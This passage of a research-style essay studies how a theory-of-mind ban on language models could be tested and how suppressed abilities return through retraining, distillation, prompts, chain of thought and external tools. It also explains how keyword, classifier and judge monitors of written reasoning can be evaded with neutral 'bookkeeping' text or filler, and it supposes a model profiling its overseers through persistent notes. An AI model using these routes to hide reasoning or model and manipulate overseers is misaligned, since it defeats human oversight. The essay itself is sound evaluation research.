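Routing may therefore capture only part of theory of mind. A module would probably absorb knowledge of what makes people angry, while the ability to work out which people missed which events could stay in the core. Removing the module to prevent deception would then leave in place the ability that deception depends on.

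An experiment could settle this, but it would need a fairly large model, because small ones did no better than chance on false beliefs in the tests by Rivière and colleagues. Researchers could train one model of a few billion parameters with a module for mental states, and a second on filtered data. They would then ask both models the matched questions about Anna, the photograph and the copied variable, testing the first model with its module on and then off. If switching the module off changes the answer about Anna from "drawer" to "jar" but doesn't change the other answers, the module holds what the ban is meant to remove.

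## Testing whether a suppressed capability comes back

A model that passes an inspection may later regain the banned ability. Other parts of the network can compensate as soon as someone disables a component. Ordinary further training can rebuild the ability unintentionally, and someone with access to the weights can restore it deliberately by fine-tuning. A user can also put enough information in the prompt for the model to work out the answer without any change to its weights. The main experiments on these four ways of regaining an ability concern facts, languages, arithmetic and names, so they apply to theory of mind only by analogy.

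### Compensation during the same run

When researchers ablate one part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss immediately, which is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. For the middle layers, changes further along the network offset about 70% of the drop in the logit of the model's preferred word. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest from late MLPs that normally lower that logit but now lowered it less. The model showed self-repair even though its developers hadn't used dropout, a training method that earlier researchers had suspected as the cause because it randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

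Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and measured

self-repair = change in the right word's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the contribution that was lost. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left.

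Backups can make important attention heads look unimportant when they are ablated. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small uses three heads to help supply "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating a head while the main heads are working, and again while they are disabled. Ranking heads by the increase identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

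Researchers disagree about whether backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened the main signal gradually in four models that were judging statements true or false. They found that another component's contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

contribution = *a* + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal has its normal strength, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If *a* is 1 and γ is −3, the component opposes the answer by 2 in normal use and supports it by 1 once the signal is gone, even though nothing has switched on. Of the 81 components tested downstream of the signal, 52 had a reliably negative γ. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes something closer to a mixture in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup response grew and the heads that had been suppressing the answer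 gradually stopped.

Self-repair is the easiest kind of return to notice because it is already present when an inspector tests the edited model. It mostly complicates the choice of what to remove. If ablating the divergence heads leaves the model's answer about Anna unchanged, those heads may still matter, so the inspector should look for backups before ruling out the original heads. Removing the backups too could do more damage to the model's handling of photographs and code.

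### Return through ordinary training

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to label names in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how distinctively they responded to place names and set the top half to zero. DistilBERT's score on the task, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915. The concept of a place had moved towards earlier layers, often into neurons that had previously responded to something similar, so rechecking only the original location would have missed it.

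Removing half of a model's neurons is imprecise, and Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the same task that needed the concept. Their ranking of neurons also worked poorly in DistilGPT2, where removing the "place" neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Still, the DistilBERT result clearly shows that training can restore what a task requires.

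Training on harmless text can also bring back suppressed information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a model that knew about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about those ten or on questions that asked for the names of different authors in the same wording. The similarly worded questions restored more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, they restored names after a few updates, while the other facts restored nothing.

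In an earlier benchmark, the topic of the training text appeared to matter most for recovery. But larger datasets got more training steps, and recovery was measured only at a fixed point, although it rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and reported the highest score reached during training, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about Harry Potter did.

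This is a problem for a ban because the control stories share most of their wording with the banned ones. If a removal also damages the model's ability to say what an old photograph shows, a developer who repairs that ability with a few hundred photograph stories may also restore the model's ability to track Anna's false belief. Yoon and colleagues suggest rewriting the forget set in many forms before unlearning. For beliefs, that would mean including emails, dialogues and incident reports as well as short stories about hidden objects.

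Whether a capability comes back also depends heavily on how it was removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had filtered dangerous biology. For comparison, they trained a model on the unfiltered data and then applied circuit breaking, which scrambles its activations on dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

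### Why training rebuilds the ability

A language model's loss on a word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to that word. Suppose a suppressed model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.1 at the end of "Anna will look in the", and a model that tracks her belief gives it 0.9. The losses are 2.30 and 0.11, so tracking the belief lowers the loss on that word by about 2.2. If only one word in 10,000 depends on someone being mistaken, a billion words of further training still include 100,000 such words, and training on nearly all of them pushes the model towards tracking false beliefs. This push is stronger the better the suppression works, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for "drawer" is *p* − 1, which is −0.9 for the suppressed model and only −0.1 for the other.

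How quickly the ability returns depends on what remains in the weights. Let the network predict Anna's belief with strength *uv*, where *u* is how well earlier layers compute the belief and *v* is how strongly later layers use it. The loss is (1 − *uv*)², and the step size is 0.1:

| Starting point | *u* | *v* | Steps until *uv* reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief computed but not used | 1 | 0 | 7 |
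| Belief hardly computed or used | 0.01 | 0.01 | 30 |

In the first row, each training step strengthens a connection to something that already works. In the second, progress is slow at first because each half is nearly useless until the other exists. Both networks would fail the same questions about Anna before training resumed, but the difference in how fast they learn can distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one.

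Training on human ratings, like training to predict text, puts pressure on a model to recover the suppressed capability, because it rewards the model for working out what the raters believe and want. Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to keep this knowledge from the model. A developer can reduce the pressure by filtering the data for every later update, or by keeping a penalty or gradient routing in place throughout.

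### Deeb and Roger's test

Measuring how fast a model relearns has an obvious problem, because the training may simply teach it the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by splitting the removed facts into two sets, *T* and *V*. They choose facts that are independent, so that knowing the year Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. They then retrain the model on *T* and test it on *V*. If the answers to *V* come back, the information must have been in the weights all along. The result is a recovery rate:

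recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same retraining

The experiments used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, mainly in Llama 3 8B. The three unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. For facts the model had learned in its original training, including historical dates and facts about dangerous biology and cybersecurity, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Retraining restored much of the forgotten information even when RMU was applied so strongly that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%.

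The exception was a set of random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had invented and taught to the model by fine-tuning. In an early version of the paper, these came back too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and some people in the dataset turned out to have more than one birthday. After Deeb and Roger corrected this, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, and a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the first two methods seem to have removed most of the information.

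Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make facts learned that way easier to remove. Experiments on invented authors, such as those by Yoon and colleagues, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is. A model's theory of mind comes largely from its original training, so the 88% figure is probably the better guide to how much of it could be recovered after a ban.

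They also tested whether the method finds information they had deliberately hidden. They taught the birthdays to the first half of a network's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The method could still miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network. It also doesn't cover skills, because nobody can divide a skill such as programming into independent facts.

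### Copying the suppressed model into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model's answers are weak evidence that a capability has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

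This suggests making suppression last by applying an ordinary unlearning method and then distilling the result, which means training a fresh network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The copy has no old weights in which the ability could survive. Lee and colleagues found that it resisted relearning much better than the suppressed model did, and in some cases about as well as a model trained on filtered data. One of their tests removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. This is closer to a ban on mind-modelling than removing facts would be, because it removes skills while keeping some closely related ones.

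Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0 the old weights stay as they are, a larger α erases more of them, and β sets the size of the noise. At its strongest, this method made relearning as hard as retraining on filtered data did, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, where the method made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the general knowledge score by about 5%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues think the results were weaker because they did too little distillation, using only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

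Distillation also suits a ban because the fresh network learns to match the suppressed model's predictions instead of the words that actually come next. If the suppressed model predicts "jar" for Anna, training does not push the copy to represent her mistake. But the copy will also learn any theory of mind that the unlearning missed, and the pressure to relearn the rest resumes as soon as the developer trains it on ordinary text.

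### Recovery from the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal can't stop a model from rebuilding an idea out of the parts it still has. A model that has forgotten tigers but knows about cats, size and stripes can reason about tigers once a prompt defines one as a big, striped cat. Removing stripes as well would damage its knowledge of zebras. They report no experiments, but the argument applies closely to Anna, since the model would keep every premise of her belief and a user could supply a one-sentence rule for combining them.

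Experiments suggest that whether a suppressed capability comes back depends on how the developer removed the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions on dangerous biology, each with a passage that contained the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well, while models with circuit breaking often couldn't use the passage. No model resisted fine-tuning combined with the passages. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) also finds that unlearned models often fail to use removed information even when the prompt states it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), an unlearned model's accuracy was still only 0.01% after it was given five examples from the forget set, compared with 78.9% before unlearning.

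Under a ban on mind-modelling, that kind of failure could be a sign of general damage. If a user writes "Anna still thinks the key is in the drawer" and asks what Anna thinks, a model should be able to answer by repeating the sentence. An inspector should therefore increase the help in stages, from the general rule to worked examples about other people and then to Anna's belief itself. A model that succeeds only once it has the rule may have lost the link between seeing and knowing, but anyone can restore that link for the length of a conversation by stating the rule. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, but here a filter would have to block an ordinary sentence about people.

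The inspector should give the original model the same help as the altered one, because the original may also have abilities that it doesn't normally use. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B identified characters' mental states with 99.4% accuracy on one benchmark but predicted their resulting behaviour with only 28.9% accuracy. It also reports that a substantial part of the missing performance was recovered without changing any weights. An inspector who tested only predictions of behaviour might conclude that a removal had worked when the original model would have failed too.

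### A relearning test for theory of mind

To adapt Deeb and Roger's test, an assessor could fine-tune the suppressed model on one type of story and test it on others. The training stories might all involve objects that someone moves unseen, while the test stories involve mislabelled boxes, lies and secretly dyed hair. The assessor would need to balance the answers so that the model can't succeed by always naming the first location.

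A more demanding version would train the model on one ATOMS category and test it on another that the developer also suppressed. Learning to predict where Anna will look shouldn't teach a model much about sarcasm, so a sudden improvement on remarks like "How helpful of you" would suggest that both abilities had been hidden together. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar effect for dangerous knowledge, where fine-tuning on removed biology also restored removed cybersecurity knowledge. Fine-tuning on irrelevant text did not, which conflicts with what Yoon and colleagues found for filler text, so an assessor should try both kinds.

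Even so, a model that improves on new story types may have learned the skill from the training rather than recovered a suppressed one. For example, it could learn from 100 stories that people don't know about events they didn't witness, then apply this to a new one. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved theory of mind across datasets, provided the training data offered no easy shortcuts. It also found such shortcuts in several popular benchmarks.

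The assessor therefore needs a reference model that never had the ability, and must give it the same fine-tuning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) shows why, in a much simpler kind of model that stores facts as a network of relations. A version retrained without the forgotten facts also improved on them when the researchers updated it, so its score before the update would have been the wrong baseline. With a reference model, the assessor can calculate

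hidden share = (suppressed − reference) / (original − reference)

where each term is a model's accuracy on the held-out story types after the same amount of fine-tuning. A value near 1 means that the ability came back almost completely, and a value near 0 means that the suppressed model learned no faster than one starting from nothing.

The figures in this example are invented. The test contains equal numbers of true and false beliefs, so a model that always answers with the object's real location scores 50%:

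| Fine-tuning stories | Original | Reference | Suppressed model A | Suppressed model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 20 | 93% | 51% | 80% | 52% |
| 100 | 94% | 55% | 90% | 57% |
| 2,500 | 95% | 84% | 94% | 85% |

Before fine-tuning, models A and B perform equally poorly. After fine-tuning on 100 stories, model A's hidden share is (90 − 55) / (94 − 55), or about 90%, so its ability was almost certainly hidden. Model B's hidden share is 5%. With 400 test stories, the two-point gap between model B and the reference is well within chance variation, so the result is consistent with removal.

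In the last row, the reference model has a recovery rate of 84/95, or 88%, by Deeb and Roger's formula after 2,500 stories. That matches the lowest rate they found for real facts, even though this model learned the skill from scratch. Without a reference model, such a result could be mistaken for recovery. Small amounts of fine-tuning are therefore the most informative when testing whether a skill was suppressed. Larger amounts still matter for safety because they show how much fine-tuning the model needs to gain the ability, whether or not it ever had it.

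Building the reference model is the hardest part of this test. It should have the same design and permitted training data as the suppressed model, including the code. But a model trained without text about minds would probably be worse at language, and might learn slowly for that reason alone. An easier substitute is an early checkpoint of the original model, saved before it could pass false-belief tests, though this would also be weaker in general. The assessor can estimate the size of this problem by teaching every model an unrelated new skill, such as an invented card game. If the reference model is slow at that too, its slow progress with Anna is weaker evidence that the suppressed model kept the capability.

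A suppressed model may also relearn slowly because its developer made it resistant to fine-tuning without removing the ability, so a single failed attempt to restore the ability is weak evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and recovered the information by trying many learning rates and training lengths. Lee and colleagues likewise judged each model by the most successful of several attempts to restore the ability.

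### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who receives a model with its theory of mind supposedly removed should ask the developer for:

- the answers to the matched questions about Anna, the photograph and the copied variable, with the wrong answers and output scores included
- if the developer ablated components, the results of a search for backups
- new probes, trained on the suppressed model at every layer and several positions, and trained again after any fine-tuning
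- relearning curves for the original, suppressed and reference models, with several amounts of fine-tuning (for instance 20, 100, 500 and 2,500 stories), several learning rates, and both full fine-tuning and LoRA
- the highest score at any point in each run, with the same number of steps for every dataset
- the effect of harmless fine-tuning on ordinary text, on photograph stories worded like the banned ones, and on other ATOMS categories
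- the results with a general rule, worked examples or the belief itself in the prompt
- a repeat of all these tests after every update to the weights, including updates that have nothing to do with people

The assessor should also have access to the weights, because the developer chose the story types and fine-tuning settings for the test and may have tuned the removal to pass it. With access, the assessor can write new stories and try to restore the ability independently.

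## Reasoning about minds in the model's written chain of thought

A model that can't work out Anna's belief internally may still work it out in writing. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer, and every word they write becomes part of the input for the next one. A model could write "Anna did not see the move, so she expects the key in the drawer" and then copy "drawer" from its own text.

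### What each written step replaces

During a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a 48-layer model computes a result in layer 40, only the last eight layers can use it. Once the model writes the result as a word, that word enters at the first layer on the next pass, so every layer can use it. Erasing or clamping can remove a belief from the activations but doesn't remove the word from the text.

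| Written step | What it replaces inside the network | What the model still needs in order to write it |
|---|---|---|
| "The key was in the drawer. Ben moved it to the jar." | Keeping both locations ready for the answer | Recall of physical facts |
| "Anna was in the garden and wasn't watching." | The lookback that fetches what a character could see | Some reason to mention her line of sight |
| "So she expects the key in the drawer." | The signal that her belief has diverged from reality | The link between seeing and knowing |
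| "She will look in the drawer." | Retrieving the old location from the story | Copying a stated belief |

The third step is the difficult one for a suppressed model. To write "drawer", it has to make the prediction that the ban was meant to prevent, and after a thorough removal it would write "jar". But the model may still retain the general fact that people who miss a change go on believing the old version, and apply it like any other if–then rule. It could also list the events that Anna witnessed and report the key's last location on the list, without writing anything about what she believes.

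Suppression may also damage the written reasoning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that zeroing the attention heads that mattered most for step-by-step reasoning cut accuracy from 65.6% to 0%, while zeroing a comparison set cut it to 37.5%. The first set also contributed when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. If belief tracking works similarly, ablating the divergence heads could also stop the model from writing the third step.

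### Early evidence from prompts and belief trackers

In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) split false-belief questions into two prompts. They first asked the model which events a character knows about, then gave it only those events and asked the question. In Anna's case, the second prompt would leave out Ben moving the key, so the model could answer "drawer" just by reporting the key's location in the shortened story.

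On false-belief questions from the ToMi benchmark, GPT-3.5 scored 67% when it answered directly but only 34% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which often led it to give the object's real location. Using one prompt to write out the character's perspective and a second to answer from it raised the score to 81%, or 96% when people wrote out the perspective instead. Doing both steps in a single prompt gave 59%. Writing therefore didn't help GPT-3.5 unless the facts the character had missed were removed from the prompt before it answered.

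Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, moved the tracking of beliefs out of the language model. Their program, SymbolicToM, keeps a graph of the world as each character sees it, and further graphs for what characters think others believe. After each event it updates the graphs of the witnesses, which in these stories means everyone in the same room. To find out where Alice will look for some celery, it gives the language model the sentences in Alice's graph with the question "Where is the celery?" On stories that each combined two false beliefs, LLaMA-7B's score rose from 17% to 99%. LLaMA-7B is very weak by today's standards and nearly all of the theory of mind was in the program, which makes the result more worrying for a ban.

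### What reasoning models gain

Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) compared a Claude model with its thinking switched on and off. The model scored perfectly on the classic false-belief tests in both settings. On 14 questions made by slightly changing familiar tests, it earned 71% of the points with thinking on and 50% with it off.

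In one of these questions, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. When Claude answered without thinking first, it said Jake believes the box contains shoes. Asked why, it corrected itself, noting that Jake had packed the box. The thinking version sometimes worked out, unprompted, who knew what before answering. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. That would mean written reasoning poses the greatest risk to a ban when suppression has left an ability weak or unreliable.

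Their paper also includes benchmark scores from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and others, on a reworded version of ToMi:

| Model and reasoning effort | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
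| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became nearly perfect on questions about false beliefs but much worse on those about true beliefs, so its average score didn't change. It had mostly become more likely to answer that people are mistaken, as DeepSeek did when Zhu and colleagues steered it. An inspector who tested only false beliefs would see a large gain from reasoning.

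Longer reasoning can also lower scores. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found that o3's accuracy on the nested beliefs in HI-ToM fell from 0.838 at the lowest effort to 0.693 at the highest. Moderate reasoning did help. Asking the ordinary version of Qwen3-32B to think step by step raised its score from 0.525 to 0.647. However, the researchers limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at that length. The limit may have caused some of the apparent collapse by cutting the reasoning off.

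Giving a model the mental states in writing isn't always enough either. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, a written reminder to consider the character's mental state more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting behaviour, to 63.2%. But on DynToM, a benchmark where mental states change over time, three models scored only 14.5% to 42.2% even when given a correct table of those states.

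### An experiment with reasoning and filler

To find out whether writing gets around a suppression, researchers could give a suppressed model and the intact original the same matched questions about Anna, the photograph and the copied variable. Each model would answer every question in three ways:

1. Directly. The researchers start the answer with "Anna will look in the" and record the next word.
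2. After free reasoning, followed by the same opening words.
3. After filler, such as dots or counting, of the same length as the model's own reasoning on that question.

Asking a model for a direct answer does not reliably prevent it from reasoning in writing. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models in the study gained 2.7 points from reasoning over the direct answers it gave on request, but 16.0 points over answers that the researchers had started for it and cut short.

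The filler shows whether any benefit comes from the content of the reasoning or just from extra computation, because filler carries no information about the problem but each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy at adding two recalled facts from 27.3% to 35.6%, but the filler had to come between the question and the answer. In one multiplication test in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Fibonacci numbers helped slightly, while lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy to nearly zero. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12.4 points on general questions, but more than 64 padding tokens severely hurt performance in most of the models. Researchers should therefore try several kinds and lengths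 of filler and use the best result.

If the intact model does well in all three conditions, the suppressed model's results would have these likely meanings:

| Direct | Filler | Free reasoning | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | The written content replaces the suppressed computation |
| Low | High | High | The network can still compute the belief internally, given more positions |
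| Low | Low | Low | The suppression also blocks the written route, or has done general damage |
| Low | High | Low | The ability survives internally, but the model's writing is damaged or misleads it |
| High | High | High | The suppression failed |

The photograph and code items would help to identify general damage. Because o3-mini's gains on false beliefs came at the expense of true ones, a model should earn credit only when it gets both versions of a story right. The researchers can then calculate how much the content of the writing restored:

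share restored = (suppressed with reasoning − suppressed with filler) / (intact with reasoning − suppressed with filler)

If the suppressed model scores 54% with filler and 88% with reasoning, and the intact model scores 96% with reasoning, the share is 34/42, or about 81%.

Swapping the two models' written reasoning would show whether the suppressed model can still use an inference that it can't produce. This would be the case if it answers correctly from the intact model's reasoning but not from its own. The researchers should repeat the swap without the sentence that names the drawer, because the model may be doing more than copying the answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) removed every sentence that declared an answer and found that those sentences didn't account for most of the benefit of reading a chain of thought.

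### The nearest tests on unlearned models

Nobody appears to have published this experiment on a model with suppressed theory of mind. The closest work concerns algorithms. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three small models forget one famous algorithm at a time, then gave them a programming problem that called for it. The models could reason at length, run code and revise failed attempts.

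Of the 20 algorithms, 11 were reinvented by at least one model without hints. After unlearning Huffman coding, a method of compressing data, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B reinvented it in 94% of attempts and the ordinary version in none. Averaged over all the algorithms, the reasoning version succeeded in 30.1% of attempts and the ordinary version in 6.6%. The reasoning version was also better at programming to begin with, so its written reasoning doesn't account for all of this difference. The unlearning may also have left some knowledge of the algorithms in place.

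Mostly simple algorithms came back, and none of the six hardest did. That is discouraging for a ban, because the rule linking what Anna saw to what she believes is much simpler than Huffman coding. When the prompt included a step-by-step explanation, the reasoning models recovered all 20 algorithms.

Suppressing a model's answers can also leave the forbidden content in its reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU to a reasoning model and found that sensitive material remained in the chain of thought. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, after unlearning facts with five methods, multi-step questions generally recovered more than simple ones. A direct question about Anna may therefore fail to reveal what a suppressed model still retains.

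### How much of the computation the writing shows

If a suppressed model reasons in writing, an inspector can read that reasoning, but it can be incomplete or come after the model has settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. It also describes work from 2025 suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when they wrote it. The two points often differed, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after it had settled. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

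Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took problems that a model had solved, put an error into one written step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The effect was weaker in a model trained specifically to reason.

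Anna's story is probably easy for an intact model, so its written reasoning may have little effect on its answer. The same story may be harder for a suppressed model, which may then depend on its written reasoning. One test is to change "Anna did not see the move" to "Anna saw the move" in each model's reasoning. If the suppressed model switches to "jar" and the intact model still answers "drawer", only the suppressed model is relying on its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning is a more useful check for the suppressed model than for the intact one.

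### Checking the text

The simplest check is a list of words such as "thinks", "believes" and "sees". It would miss "Anna was in the garden, so she will look in the drawer" and flag "the compiler expects a list". Blocking forbidden words while the model writes has similar limits. When Zhao and colleagues prevented four reasoning models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, the models' success rate fell by 23 percentage points on average, but they still solved 92.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 98.8% before.

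A classifier trained on labelled passages can use more than single words, but it will also learn any mistakes in the labels. Jia and Mu first used keywords to label whether a model had ignored, corrected or followed an error, and a probe on the model's activations predicted these labels with 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 75.0% after a language model relabelled the difficult cases, so the first score had mostly measured how well the probe reproduced the keyword rule. A text classifier trained on passages selected by a word list could get a similarly high and misleading score.

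A second language model could read the reasoning and judge whether it infers anyone's mental state, but its judgement may depend heavily on its instructions. Jia and Mu tried four sets of instructions on the same 15,336 passages, and the share the judge labelled as silently ignoring an error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. It is arguably easier to tell whether a passage ignores an error than whether it infers someone's mental state.

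All three checks can fail when a model writes its belief tracking as neutral bookkeeping:

> Store A: key = drawer. No access after 9:00. Store B: key = jar, updated 9:05. The query goes to store A. Return: drawer.

These lines contain no mental vocabulary and could also correctly describe an out-of-date backup. A judge reading the reasoning could match store A to Anna only if it also had her story. A model could write this way without intending to disguise anything, since Sahin and colleagues found that much of the same machinery handles both beliefs and copied variables.

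Altering the story is a better test than reading the wording. The inspector reruns the model on a version in which Anna watches through the window. If store A now contains "jar" and the model uses it to predict where she will look, the store represents her belief, whatever the model calls it. This test still requires legible reasoning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that reason in special tokens with no meaning in any human language, and Kimi K2.5 can produce useful filler by itself. When its instructions forbade reasoning in words, it wrote filler in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. Penalising written reasoning about minds during training could make such reasoning harder to detect, because the model may learn to keep the inference and change or drop the words.

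### The weights or the whole system

A ban could apply to a model's weights or to everything the model works with, including its notes, its tools and other models it consults. SymbolicToM would comply with a ban that covered only the weights, since LLaMA-7B only had to say where an object was. But the system as a whole predicted almost perfectly where mistaken people would look.

Which version makes sense depends on the danger. An AI that manipulates someone harms them just as much if it keeps its record of their beliefs in a file. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits also concerns the whole system, because it applies to any component that models the engineers. If the worry is that a detailed simulation might itself be a person, moving the simulation to another model doesn't remove that worry.

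A ban that covers only the weights is easier to test, and it may be the only kind a developer can attempt for a downloadable model, because users can add any tools they like. A company hosting a model can control its tools, but it also has to consider what passes between components. A suppressed model could send Anna's story to an ordinary chatbot and get back the answer "drawer". A filter on those messages would face the same bookkeeping problem as a filter on the model's reasoning. Notes that last between sessions are another risk, because a model could use them to build up a profile of each overseer without ever holding all of that information in its activations at once.

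Outside help may have limits. In the algorithm experiments, feedback from a stronger model on failed attempts raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 20.5% to 36.6%, but Qwen3-4B didn't recover any additional algorithms. The stronger model only commented on the failures, though, while a chatbot that receives Anna's story can answer the question outright.

An inspector should therefore repeat the three-way experiment with the system's usual notes and tools, and then again with each of them removed. This is realistic for a system that designs proteins, which may need only a structure database and a physics simulator. It is less realistic for a general assistant with web access, which can reach other language models through any site that hosts one.
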